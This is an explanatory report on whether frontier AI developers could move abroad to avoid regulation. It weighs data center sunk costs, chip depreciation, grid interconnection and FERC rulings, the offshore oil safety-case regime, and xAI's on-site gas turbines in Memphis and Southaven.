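# Data centers, power and chips as limits on where frontier AI can be developed

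## The claim that AI can move, and what held older industries in place

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They depend on data centers, industrial buildings that house thousands of computer chips and supply them with power and cooling. Data centers provide compute, the capacity to train and run models. In a training run, many thousands of chips work on one computation for weeks or months to produce the model weights, a file of numbers that constitutes the trained model. Inference is the later stage of running the model to answer requests or do work. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, explains that both stages need large data centers. Training requires thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, and serving a model to the public efficiently requires the same kind of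 facility.

A common objection to strict rules for frontier AI developers is that the companies will leave. A refinery or an offshore oil platform stays where its owner built it, so the regulator knows where to find it and the owner has a lot to lose by defying the regulator. AI seems easier to move because it is software, but frontier developers also rely on inputs that are costly, slow or unlawful to move or replace: gigawatt data centers, grid connections, chips under export controls (rules that require government permission to send listed goods or technology out of a country), scarce specialists and very large amounts of capital. How much leverage these inputs give a government depends on how hard each one is to move or replace, and on what the government is asking for.

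### The mobility claim

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. He argues that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome can continue its work under a laxer government. He gives no example of a developer that has done this, so his argument depends on whether such a move is technically and commercially possible.

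Much of what a frontier AI developer needs can move. A model's weights are a file, and one trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company can own its data center, put its own machines in a building that a specialist firm runs (colocation, about 40% of the industry on Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate), or rent machines over the internet. A renter seems able to leave a country by ending one contract and signing another. The people who know how to design a large training run are few compared with the workforce of an oil company or a car maker, and they would find work in most rich countries. Governments also court AI companies. Austria reportedly urged the European Union to explore attracting Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty*. This is weak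 evidence that a developer could move, since a government may want one without being able to house it.

The claim that AI development can move was stronger a few years ago. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, large enough to host a major training run at the time, though only a small fraction had suitable chips. If several hundred buildings on three continents are suitable, no single government can keep a training run within its borders. A developer that wants a gigawatt at one site, a hundred times as much power, has far fewer locations to choose from.

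A government may soften a rule just because it believes an AI company could leave, and AI companies have at times openly threatened to do so. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, treats this as strategic competition in which governments use AI rules to promote national interests and companies try to capture the rules. Everyone has to weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage (companies shopping for the mildest regime) against the risk of a patchwork of incompatible laws. An article in ProMarket on the same framework describes companies playing jurisdictions off against one another, and cites the French developer Mistral as having partly succeeded in the EU. If that is right, it matters a good deal whether the threat to leave is credible, and experts disagree about this. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American executive branch could block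 a departure, and probably would.

### Another site, another state, another country

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "move", for actions that differ enormously in difficulty.

A developer can move to another site under the same national government. It might shift a training run to a data center a few hundred miles away, or build its next data center in a friendlier county. Such a move frees the developer only from requirements set by a local authority, such as a condition in a building permit. The national regulator keeps the same powers over it.

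AI development can move to another state within a federation, which in practice mostly means the United States. A developer that moves its computing out of a state is no longer subject to that state's laws on data centers, but it must still follow federal law and any state law that applies to all companies selling to the state's residents.

The developer can also move to another country. Only this kind of move takes it beyond national rules tied to the place of development, and it is usually what people mean when they say AI can move. But the developer then faces export controls on its chips and has to consider whether its staff and investors will follow. The country it left can still regulate what it sells there.

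A developer can move the parts of its business separately. It could run training in one country and inference in a second while its headquarters and researchers stay in a third. Whether AI can move therefore depends on the part in question, and a regulator needs to know which part a given rule applies to and how far that part would have to move to be outside the rule's reach.

### How an offshore platform is regulated

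People usually compare AI with older industries loosely, so a detailed example helps. Britain regulates offshore oil and gas through a site-based regime, in which an operator needs permission to run a hazardous plant at a fixed place, and the regulator can inspect the plant and stop it. The regime aims to reduce the risks from major accident hazards to people who work on offshore installations and in connected activities, according to *Safety cases* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*.

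1. The company that will operate a new production platform tells the regulator about the design early enough to take account of its comments. It must also set up a scheme under which an independent verifier examines the parts whose failure could cause a major accident.
2. The operator writes a safety case. This document has to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and taken suitable measures against it, and that its management system is good enough to keep to the law.
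3. The safety case goes to the regulator, normally at least six months before operation begins. The platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted it.
4. Once the platform is running, the operator must follow the procedures in its own safety case, and failing to do so is a crime, subject to narrow defences. It must review the whole case at least every five years.
5. The regulator can order revisions. If it does not accept what the operator sends back, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must stop until the suspension ends. It can also prohibit operation if it considers the measures in the case insufficient.

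The HSE and the Secretary of State jointly regulate offshore oil and gas. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* calls the joint body the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Inspectors' right of entry comes from the parent statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, much of which applies offshore.

The operator does most of the work of showing that a platform is safe, because it knows the plant better than any official does. It must write down what it knows and then follow what it wrote. The regulator can keep a very expensive platform out of production until it is persuaded that the platform is safe, without having to prove that the platform is dangerous.

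That arrangement depends on the operator being unable to move the platform elsewhere. The regulations define a fixed installation as one that cannot move "without major dismantling or modification", and the operator cannot dismantle it until the regulator has accepted a revised safety case.

A mobile drilling rig can leave British waters for another country's, taking much of its value with it. The regulations deal with this by requiring an accepted safety case before the owner moves the rig into position to work, normally with three months' notice. The owner complies because the oil is under British waters and no other government can offer that particular field. The industry is therefore held in place by both steel structures that their owners cannot take away and a resource that nobody can move. AI clearly has something like the first constraint, but it is much less obvious that it has anything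 like the second, since computation doesn't have to happen in one particular place. The best candidates for the second are a scarce supply of power or chips and access to a large market.

### When a company stays and complies

Regulatory leverage is the power to impose a duty because refusing or leaving would cost the company more than complying. For the case of leaving, a simple inequality captures most of this. It is this report's own simplification and leaves out a good deal. A company complies when

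C < S + (d × v) + L

where C is the cost of complying, S is the investment the company would leave behind, d is the delay in months that moving would cause, v is the value of a month to the company, and L is the value of any access to chips, money and customers that it would lose by going.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer owns a site that cost $10 billion and would sell for $6 billion, so that S is $4 billion. Moving would delay its work by six months, at $1 billion a month, but it would keep all its current access. Leaving then costs $10 billion. An inspection regime that costs the company $300 million over the life of the site is far too little to drive it out. A rule that stopped it from training models for a year would cost it $12 billion, so leaving would be cheaper. The anchors are the same in both cases. Saying that a government "has leverage over AI" is therefore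 incomplete, because leverage depends on both the company and the rule.

The terms can also be smaller than they look. If the developer can build its new site while the old one keeps running, it avoids most of the delay, and in the example the cost of leaving drops to $4 billion. If it rents, S is whatever remains on its contract, and the site operator, the company that owns or runs the data center, bears the loss on the building. A regulator might then have strong leverage over the site operator but little over the developer whose conduct it wants to change.

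The factors the inequality omits mostly concern the government. If a frontier developer left, the host country would lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps strategic advantage, and a government that fears this may not use the leverage it has. Companies can also lobby, sue or comply in name only.

### The obsolescing bargain

The S term changes over the life of an investment. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon set out a well-known theory of what follows for multinational companies. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts that Vernon saw a standing conflict between firms that operate globally and states confined to their own territory. His "obsolescing bargain" describes how the balance between them shifts in the extraction of natural resources.

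Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, lay out the steps. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries and has skills the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. The company then puts its money into a mine or an oil field. This is sunk investment, money spent on something the company cannot move or resell for near its cost, and it gives the host leverage over the company. Over time, local firms learn the business and the host needs the foreigners less. If profits are higher than expected and flow abroad, the original terms start to look like a bad deal. The host then demands more, from higher taxes to expropriation. In the notation above, S is zero the day before construction starts and very large the day after it ends.

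The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s seemed to support Vernon's theory, but even then companies were less helpless than it suggests. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda received no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly the full value of its investments. Canada's National Energy Program complicates the view of oil as an industry that cannot leave. The wells stayed in place, but according to an account that Eden and colleagues cite, the oil companies defeated the program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of Canada and cancelling new investments.

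The theory does worse outside natural resources. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that bargaining power explained the terms companies got, but found no inherent shift of power toward the host country. Where technology kept changing and a plant was part of a global network, the company's position weakened very slowly and could even improve. A study of foreign car makers in Mexico found that the government was strongest when the companies were seeking entry to the Mexican market, and weaker once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. By 2004, the common view among international business scholars was that these bargains seldom obsolesced in practice, according to Eden and colleagues, who propose keeping Vernon's attention to each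 side's goals, resources and constraints but dropping the assumption that power always ends up with the host.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to safety rules. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent kept. A host country too weak to take part of a company from its owners might still easily require the company to write a safety case, which is a far smaller demand.

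Frontier AI has features of both kinds of industry. A gigawatt data center is a sunk investment, much like a mine, but the technology inside it changes as fast as in anything Kobrin studied, and the host wants the next generation as well as the present one. While the industry keeps growing, a frontier developer is also on both sides of Vernon's dividing line, with one site finished and another still to be placed. The host government has power over the finished site, but the developer can still take the next one elsewhere, as the oil companies did with their rigs, so a government that presses hard on the first risks losing the second.

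## What is fixed in a gigawatt data center

Most of the cost of a gigawatt data center is equipment that its owner could move to another country. Servers and networking equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of a large AI site, and workers can unbolt them and install them in another building. The rest is land, buildings, cooling and electrical plant, most of which stays in place.

### The largest sites

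Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It usually measures size by IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware, excluding cooling and losses. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026, version of November 6) ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), follows with about 946 MW. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

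These figures have a large margin of error. Epoch often counts the cooling units in an image, estimates from their fans and dimensions how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the machines inside. About 80% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The estimates can also change abruptly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the figure for Abilene rose from 421 to 824 MW between October 28 and November 1, partly because Epoch revised it and partly because construction had advanced.

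| Site | Owner of the chips | User | IT power | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | Capacity per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

An H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By this measure Colossus 2 was already the largest site in early November, although New Carlisle had more power, because the two sites use different chips. Colossus 2 runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300, while New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium2, which delivers about a third less peak computing per megawatt. Amazon believes it can get more computing from the same electricity by packing in twice as many of its simpler chips, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s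 biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Epoch AI's estimates don't support this, though peak speed is a theoretical maximum and the chips may compare differently in real use. By late November Epoch had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which put the site first in both power and peak computing.

### The parts of a site

Land is the most obviously immovable part of a data center, but it is a tiny share of the cost. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At Colossus 2, xAI paid $80 million for three parcels, including an existing warehouse, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*. Epoch puts the capital cost of all of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in mid-2026. Land also doesn't wear out, and an owner who leaves can sell it.

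The building shell also stays. It can be an ordinary building, and SpaceXAI converted a former Electrolux building into the first Colossus site. Shells last much longer than what goes inside them. In a cost model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI assigns an annual cost of 13 cents per dollar spent on the facility and 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and networking. At interest rates between 6% and 10%, those figures imply a life of about eleven to fifteen years for the facility and five to six for the servers.

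Cooling is partly built in and partly removable. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet slightly over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid carries it from metal plates on the chips to water, and the water carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside. The pipes are part of the building. Chillers could last as long as the building, but they are separate machines and may be removed much sooner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that by February 2026, about a year and a half after the site opened, workers had disconnected or removed all of its air-cooled chillers, and the site relied on cooling towers instead.

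In a data center's electrical plant, a substation lowers the voltage of the incoming power, distribution equipment carries the power to the racks, and batteries and diesel generators cover interruptions, as Pilz and Heim explain. An owner could truck the batteries and generators to another site, but a substation is of little use without the power lines that feed it, which would stay behind.

An owner who moved a data center's chips could also take much of the fast network that links them, although cabling laid out for one hall may not suit another. Epoch counts the cost of this network with the servers. The fiber that connects the site to the outside world would stay in the ground.

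The chips are by far the most valuable part and also the easiest to transport. A gigawatt of servers would fill fewer than 10,000 standard Nvidia racks, each holding more than $3 million of equipment on Epoch's cost figures, so freight is a small expense by comparison. It is harder to find another building with enough power and liquid cooling and, if that building is abroad, to get permission to export the chips.

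How long chips remain worth running is uncertain. In Epoch's model, a gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three.

### How long a site takes to build

Construction time limits how long a move could delay a company. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power were running by June 2025, sixteen months later, and the site passed 1,000 MW after another sixteen months. SpaceXAI was much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it began clearing land next to the existing building in February 2025, had its first 239 MW running in October, and reached 946 MW in June 2026.

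In November 2025, Epoch estimated that the sites it was tracking would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. Some of those dates were forecasts. The low end came from xAI, which projected 12 months for Colossus 2, but the site seems to have taken between 13 and 16.

By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a building's roof and switching the building on, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Bringing relocated chips back into use would probably take about as long if the new building were otherwise finished.

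The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a trend fitted by Epoch AI. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which is faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### What a departing company would leave behind

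Epoch AI's cost estimates help estimate the investment a company would lose by leaving. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its *Methodology* now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. The two estimates are almost the same after converting units, since IT power is 1.14 times server power. Epoch also gives a figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which covers both hardware and construction and matches the $30 billion IT hardware figure by coincidence.

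A company that is the sole owner of a new site with one gigawatt of server power would abandon $14 billion of land, buildings and plant if it left with its chips and networking equipment. If it had to leave that hardware behind as well, the total would be $44 billion.

Both amounts shrink as the site ages. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the hardware loses its value evenly over five years and everything else does so over fourteen. Before any sale, the company would then leave behind:

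| Age of the site | Leaves with its chips | Leaves without them |
|---|---|---|
| New | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| 2.5 years | $11.5 billion | $26.5 billion |
| 5 years | $9 billion | $9 billion |

Two thirds of the investment in a data center loses its value within a few years, and only new purchases restore it. The chips are worth nothing by the fifth year, so it no longer matters whether they can be moved. A company planning to leave could stop buying chips for the old site and wait. This differs from the obsolescing bargain, in which a mine's owner is tied to the site for as long as there is ore in it.

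Moving the chips to a new site is also expensive. If $30 billion of hardware depreciates evenly over five years, it loses $500 million of value a month whether or not it is running. Five months of transport and installation would cost $2.5 billion in depreciation, not counting the work the chips could have done in that time.

The amounts in the table also assume that nobody else wants the site, which is unrealistic while computing capacity is scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, and expected to have access within the month. The site changed users, but the building and hardware stayed in place. If a company could sell its land, buildings and plant for 70% of what it paid, moving out of a new site and taking its chips would cost it about $4 billion instead of $14 billion.

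Whether such a buyer appears depends partly on the rule that drove the seller out. If the seller left to avoid a duty that a rival is willing to accept, the rival may pay close to full price. If the government has banned large training runs at the site, the next developer faces the same ban, so the site is worth only what it can earn from inference or ordinary cloud computing. Broad rules therefore lower the resale value and make leaving more expensive, but they also make staying more expensive, so it isn't obvious that they give the government more leverage overall.

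### Whose investment is sunk

In the example, one company owns everything. Google and Meta come fairly close, since they run their own models on their own chips at many of their sites. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing capacity under long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and others.

At Epoch's rates, Amazon's hardware at New Carlisle would have cost about $27 billion, and the land, buildings and plant about $12 billion. If Anthropic left, Amazon would still have the site and need another use for it.

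Ownership at Abilene is more divided. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the campus. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. By the same rates, the hardware cost about $21 billion and the rest about $10 billion. A second Texas site in Stargate, OpenAI's program of large data centers, has the same structure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists Vantage, a data center company, as the developer, Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user, and projects a capital cost of $53 billion.

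Leaving can still be expensive for a tenant. Epoch estimates that owning and running a site costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. A developer renting a whole gigawatt at that price, with three years left on the contract and no right to cancel, would owe $25.5 billion even if it left. That is nearly as much as the owner in the table loses by abandoning a 2.5-year-old site with all its chips. If the operator found another tenant, it might release the developer from part of the debt. The contract terms that determine how much is owed are often secret, so a government may not know how much leaving would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

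A tenant can also make investments that aren't included in the cost of the building. Anthropic's engineers worked on Trainium2 with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, and software tuned for one chip needs work before it runs well on another. This ties Anthropic to Amazon more than to Indiana. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that by October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips at Amazon sites in three states.

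A government that threatens to close the New Carlisle data center puts pressure on Amazon first. Amazon has strong reasons to keep the site open, and could write the government's demands into its contract with Anthropic. It could also replace Anthropic with a customer that worries the government less, in which case the government could no longer use the site to pressure Anthropic.

### Capacity that has no site yet

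Existing sites make up a small part of the capacity frontier developers expect to use. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's work, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If that continued for two years, the total would be about eleven times as large, and everything installed today would be 9% of it, or between 6% and 14% across the interval. The single-site record is a poor guide to this share, because one campus can double in size while the industry's total grows faster or slower.

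Much of the other 91% already has a site, because construction has begun. The exact share depends on how long construction takes. If every new site took sixteen months from land clearing to first operation, as New Carlisle did, capacity due to open in the next sixteen months would already have a site, while capacity due in the eight months after that could still go anywhere. On Epoch's growth trend, those eight months account for about 55% of total capacity two years from now. The share that could still go anywhere would be about 80% if construction took eight months, as it did for Colossus 2, and zero if it took two years.

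These shares are probably too high. Companies often add buildings where they already have land and power. New Carlisle is due to reach 1,925 MW in 2028 with fourteen more buildings, and Colossus 2 should reach about 1,531 MW in 2027. Operators can also put newer chips into old halls and get more computing from the same power.

Power capacity tracks the number of buildings more closely than computing capacity does, and it grows more slowly, though still very fast. In late 2025, AI data centers in the United States used around 5 gigawatts, and Epoch expected them to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

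Developers commit to sites years ahead. In April 2026 Stargate had 0.6 gigawatts running at Abilene and six more American sites under construction, with more than 9 gigawatts projected by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But developers can abandon a plan much more easily than a building. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe. At Goodnight, another Texas site, Crusoe cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

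A site that a developer cannot easily leave today may also matter much less to it in two years. Papillion was the largest AI data center by computing capacity in August 2024, with 80,000 H100 equivalents. Its capacity was the same in May 2026, and a month later Colossus 2 had about fourteen times as much.

Companies may build less than they have announced. The data centers above 100 MW announced in 2025 would need twice as much power as those announced in 2024, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Colocation firms, which build for other companies' hardware, account for 80% of that demand. Uptime, which advises the data center industry, doubts that heavily strained power grids can support it, particularly in North America.

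## Electric power and grid connections

A finished data center can't run without electricity, and a large grid connection can take years. A developer can shorten the wait by burning gas on site, but it then needs turbines, a pipeline and an air permit. A site with working power is therefore hard to replace quickly, and much harder if the replacement needs a grid connection than if it burns gas.

### From request to power

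Interconnection is the approval and construction of a link between a large electricity user or generator and the grid. Details vary between utilities, but a large user in the United States usually goes through these steps:

1. The site operator asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date and pays a deposit. One utility usually serves each area, so whoever picks the land has mostly picked the utility as well.
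2. The utility and the owner of the high-voltage lines, often the same company, study whether the existing equipment could serve the new user when demand is at its highest. Many regions also have a grid operator, an organization that runs the high-voltage network for many utilities, and it checks the effects on the wider region.
3. If the study shows that the network is too weak, the owner of the lines plans upgrades, such as a new substation or line. This is often the slowest step, because a long line needs a route, and state authorities usually have to approve it.
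4. The utility and the customer sign a contract that covers price, minimum payments and financial guarantees. A state utility commission sets or approves the rates and sometimes reviews the contract itself.
5. The utility tests the connection and switches it on (energization), often in stages as the buildings fill up.

The length of this whole process is poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts it at over 55 months for requests of 200 MW or more, but doesn't break that down by step or define when the period begins and ends. The figure is also old for this industry, since Epoch published it when OpenAI's Abilene site had only 240 MW. Epoch presents it as a figure for large users, but it might describe power plants, which have their own interconnection queues and better public records.

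Epoch's later data on Stargate suggest that some projects move faster. The site in Saline Township, Michigan, will get all its power from the local utility, and Epoch AI projects that it will be complete in late 2028. A 55-month wait ending in December 2028 would have begun in May 2024, eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. The property developer may have applied that early, but it seems more likely that the utility is working faster than Epoch's figure implies. Companies also look for places where the grid has spare capacity, so their projects should take less time than the average request. A wait of four or five years is plausible where the grid is full but a poor estimate for the sites that companies choose.

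Part of the wait for a grid connection comes from planning for the few hours a year when demand is extreme. Norris and colleagues (2025) estimate that the existing American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they agreed to reduce their computing for about 22 hours a year. That is about fifteen times what AI data centers in the country used in late 2025. A developer that accepts such interruptions might get power much sooner. But the estimate is for the whole country, and a particular site may still need a new power line.

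Utilities have financial reasons to be slow too. If a utility builds a line for one enormous customer and the customer goes bankrupt, the utility or its other customers have to pay for the line. Epoch thinks this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies to build data centers for them.

### Federal and state authority

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, while the states regulate retail sales. A data center usually buys its power at retail from a utility, which needs the interstate network to deliver it, so connecting a data center involves both federal and state regulators.

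| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How grid operators and line owners study a request for transmission service | FERC, by approving their tariffs |
| Retail rates and conditions | State utility commission |
| Where power plants go | State |
| Whether a company may build an interstate gas pipeline | FERC |
| Air permit for a power plant | Usually a state agency, under federal law |

A tariff here is the published set of rates and conditions for using a network. In June 2026 FERC claimed exclusive authority over how tariffs handle studies for large users, including whether new lines are needed, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC declined to decide how far its authority extends over the rest of the process, and said it was leaving power plant siting and retail sale terms to the states.

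FERC's authority also varies by region. It regulates six regional grid operators, but most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Three of the seven Stargate sites are in Texas. Much of the Southeast has no regional grid operator.

### FERC's orders to the grid operators

In December 2025 FERC took up the case of data centers built right beside power plants, an arrangement known as co-location. It was responding to a problem at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which covers a region from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. Connecting to PJM's network had become so slow that large users preferred co-location, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. FERC found that PJM's tariff lacked clear rules for this and ordered it to offer three new services:

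- a temporary service, under which a data center draws power from the grid when there is some to spare, until the upgrades for full service are complete;
- a firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts, which the data center may not exceed;
- a non-firm service, which PJM can interrupt.

Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW power plant. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan lines and generating capacity for only that much, which could make the upgrades far smaller. But if the power plant broke down, the data center would have to cut its use by up to 900 MW.

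FERC largely upheld this order on June 18, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). Customers in PJM could previously reduce their transmission charges by subtracting any amount of load that they served with their own generation. FERC also approved a limit on this subtraction of 50 MW at one location, apart from some exemptions and arrangements under contract by December 18, 2025. Co-location may be quicker than an ordinary connection, but a plant owner that wants an existing plant to serve a data center must still wait for PJM's studies and pay for any upgrades.

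On the same day, FERC gave all six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones, and 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. The orders followed an October 2025 proposal from the Secretary of Energy covering users above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that FERC commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

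In PJM's case, FERC raised the idea of a standard agreement that would make large users bear the costs and risks of upgrades built for them. This could tie developers more closely to a site, since they would probably owe the money even if they left.

PJM also has too few power plants. It holds auctions in which plant owners commit to having capacity available in a later year. The July 2026 auction, for 2028/2029, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM proposed a special purchase of new capacity to fill the gap, but FERC suspended it until February 28, 2027, while examining who should pay. Even if the purchase goes ahead, the new plants would have until 2032/2033 to start operating.

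PJM also wanted large users to bring their own new generation or be the first to lose power in an emergency. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, 2026, saying that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC let PJM go ahead with a registry of large users, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but that state regulators had to write that rule.

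The October ruling leaves states with more direct power than FERC over a particular data center. A state can set the terms on which the data center buys electricity and decide whether it loses power first in a shortage. States can also delay projects, as with the pause on connections in Texas and moratoria elsewhere, which a later section covers. FERC sets the rules for the studies that a project has to wait for, and in 2025 and 2026 it used that authority mainly to speed up connections.

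### Generating power on site

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the grid can use a power plant built at the data center (on-site generation), with or without a grid connection. At least three of the seven Stargate sites use or will use on-site gas plants. Abilene combines gas with grid power, while Epoch AI lists gas as the only power source for Shackelford County in Texas and Doña Ana County in New Mexico. Milam County, also in Texas, will have on-site generation of a type that Epoch couldn't identify.

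The Shackelford and Doña Ana sites together account for 4.2 gigawatts, about 45% of Stargate's planned capacity. When Epoch wrote about decentralized training, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power, so companies' plans have changed quickly.

Epoch expects on-site gas to save Stargate time but raise its costs. Companies have generally treated it as a stopgap. Crusoe planned to move Abilene onto the grid over time, and xAI's first Colossus site eventually used its own generation during peak hours and grid power the rest of the time. A site that starts on gas may therefore still be waiting for a grid connection.

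Gas turbines are scarce, and some large models have waits of more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. That is longer than Epoch's figure of 55 months for a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of that wait by using many small units. SpaceX, the rocket manufacturer that owns xAI, is building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant from 41 turbines of about 16 to 50 MW each, according to Begeek's *SpaceX repousse la fin des turbines controversées jusqu’en 2027*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years and has begun making turbine blades itself, which few other developers have the manufacturing capability to do.

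A gigawatt of gas generation usually requires a large pipeline, which limits where it can be built. FERC reviews proposals for new interstate pipelines, so a company that turns to gas to avoid the federal rules on transmission may still need FERC's approval for its fuel supply.

The federal Clean Air Act also requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. State agencies usually issue these permits, and xAI's experience shows how much the outcome depends on the agency.

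### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has built much faster than a normal grid connection would allow, partly by running turbines without air permits. At Colossus 1 in Memphis it ran as many as 35 turbines that, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had no permits. It then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts.

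For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines about a mile from the data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and told xAI that the company needed no air permit. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI installed the turbines between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 on site by April 2026, totaling at least 495 MW.

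The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. In March, Mississippi's permit board allowed an xAI subsidiary to build the 41 permanent turbines, after a process that MDEQ says took about seven months. The temporary turbines kept running in the meantime.

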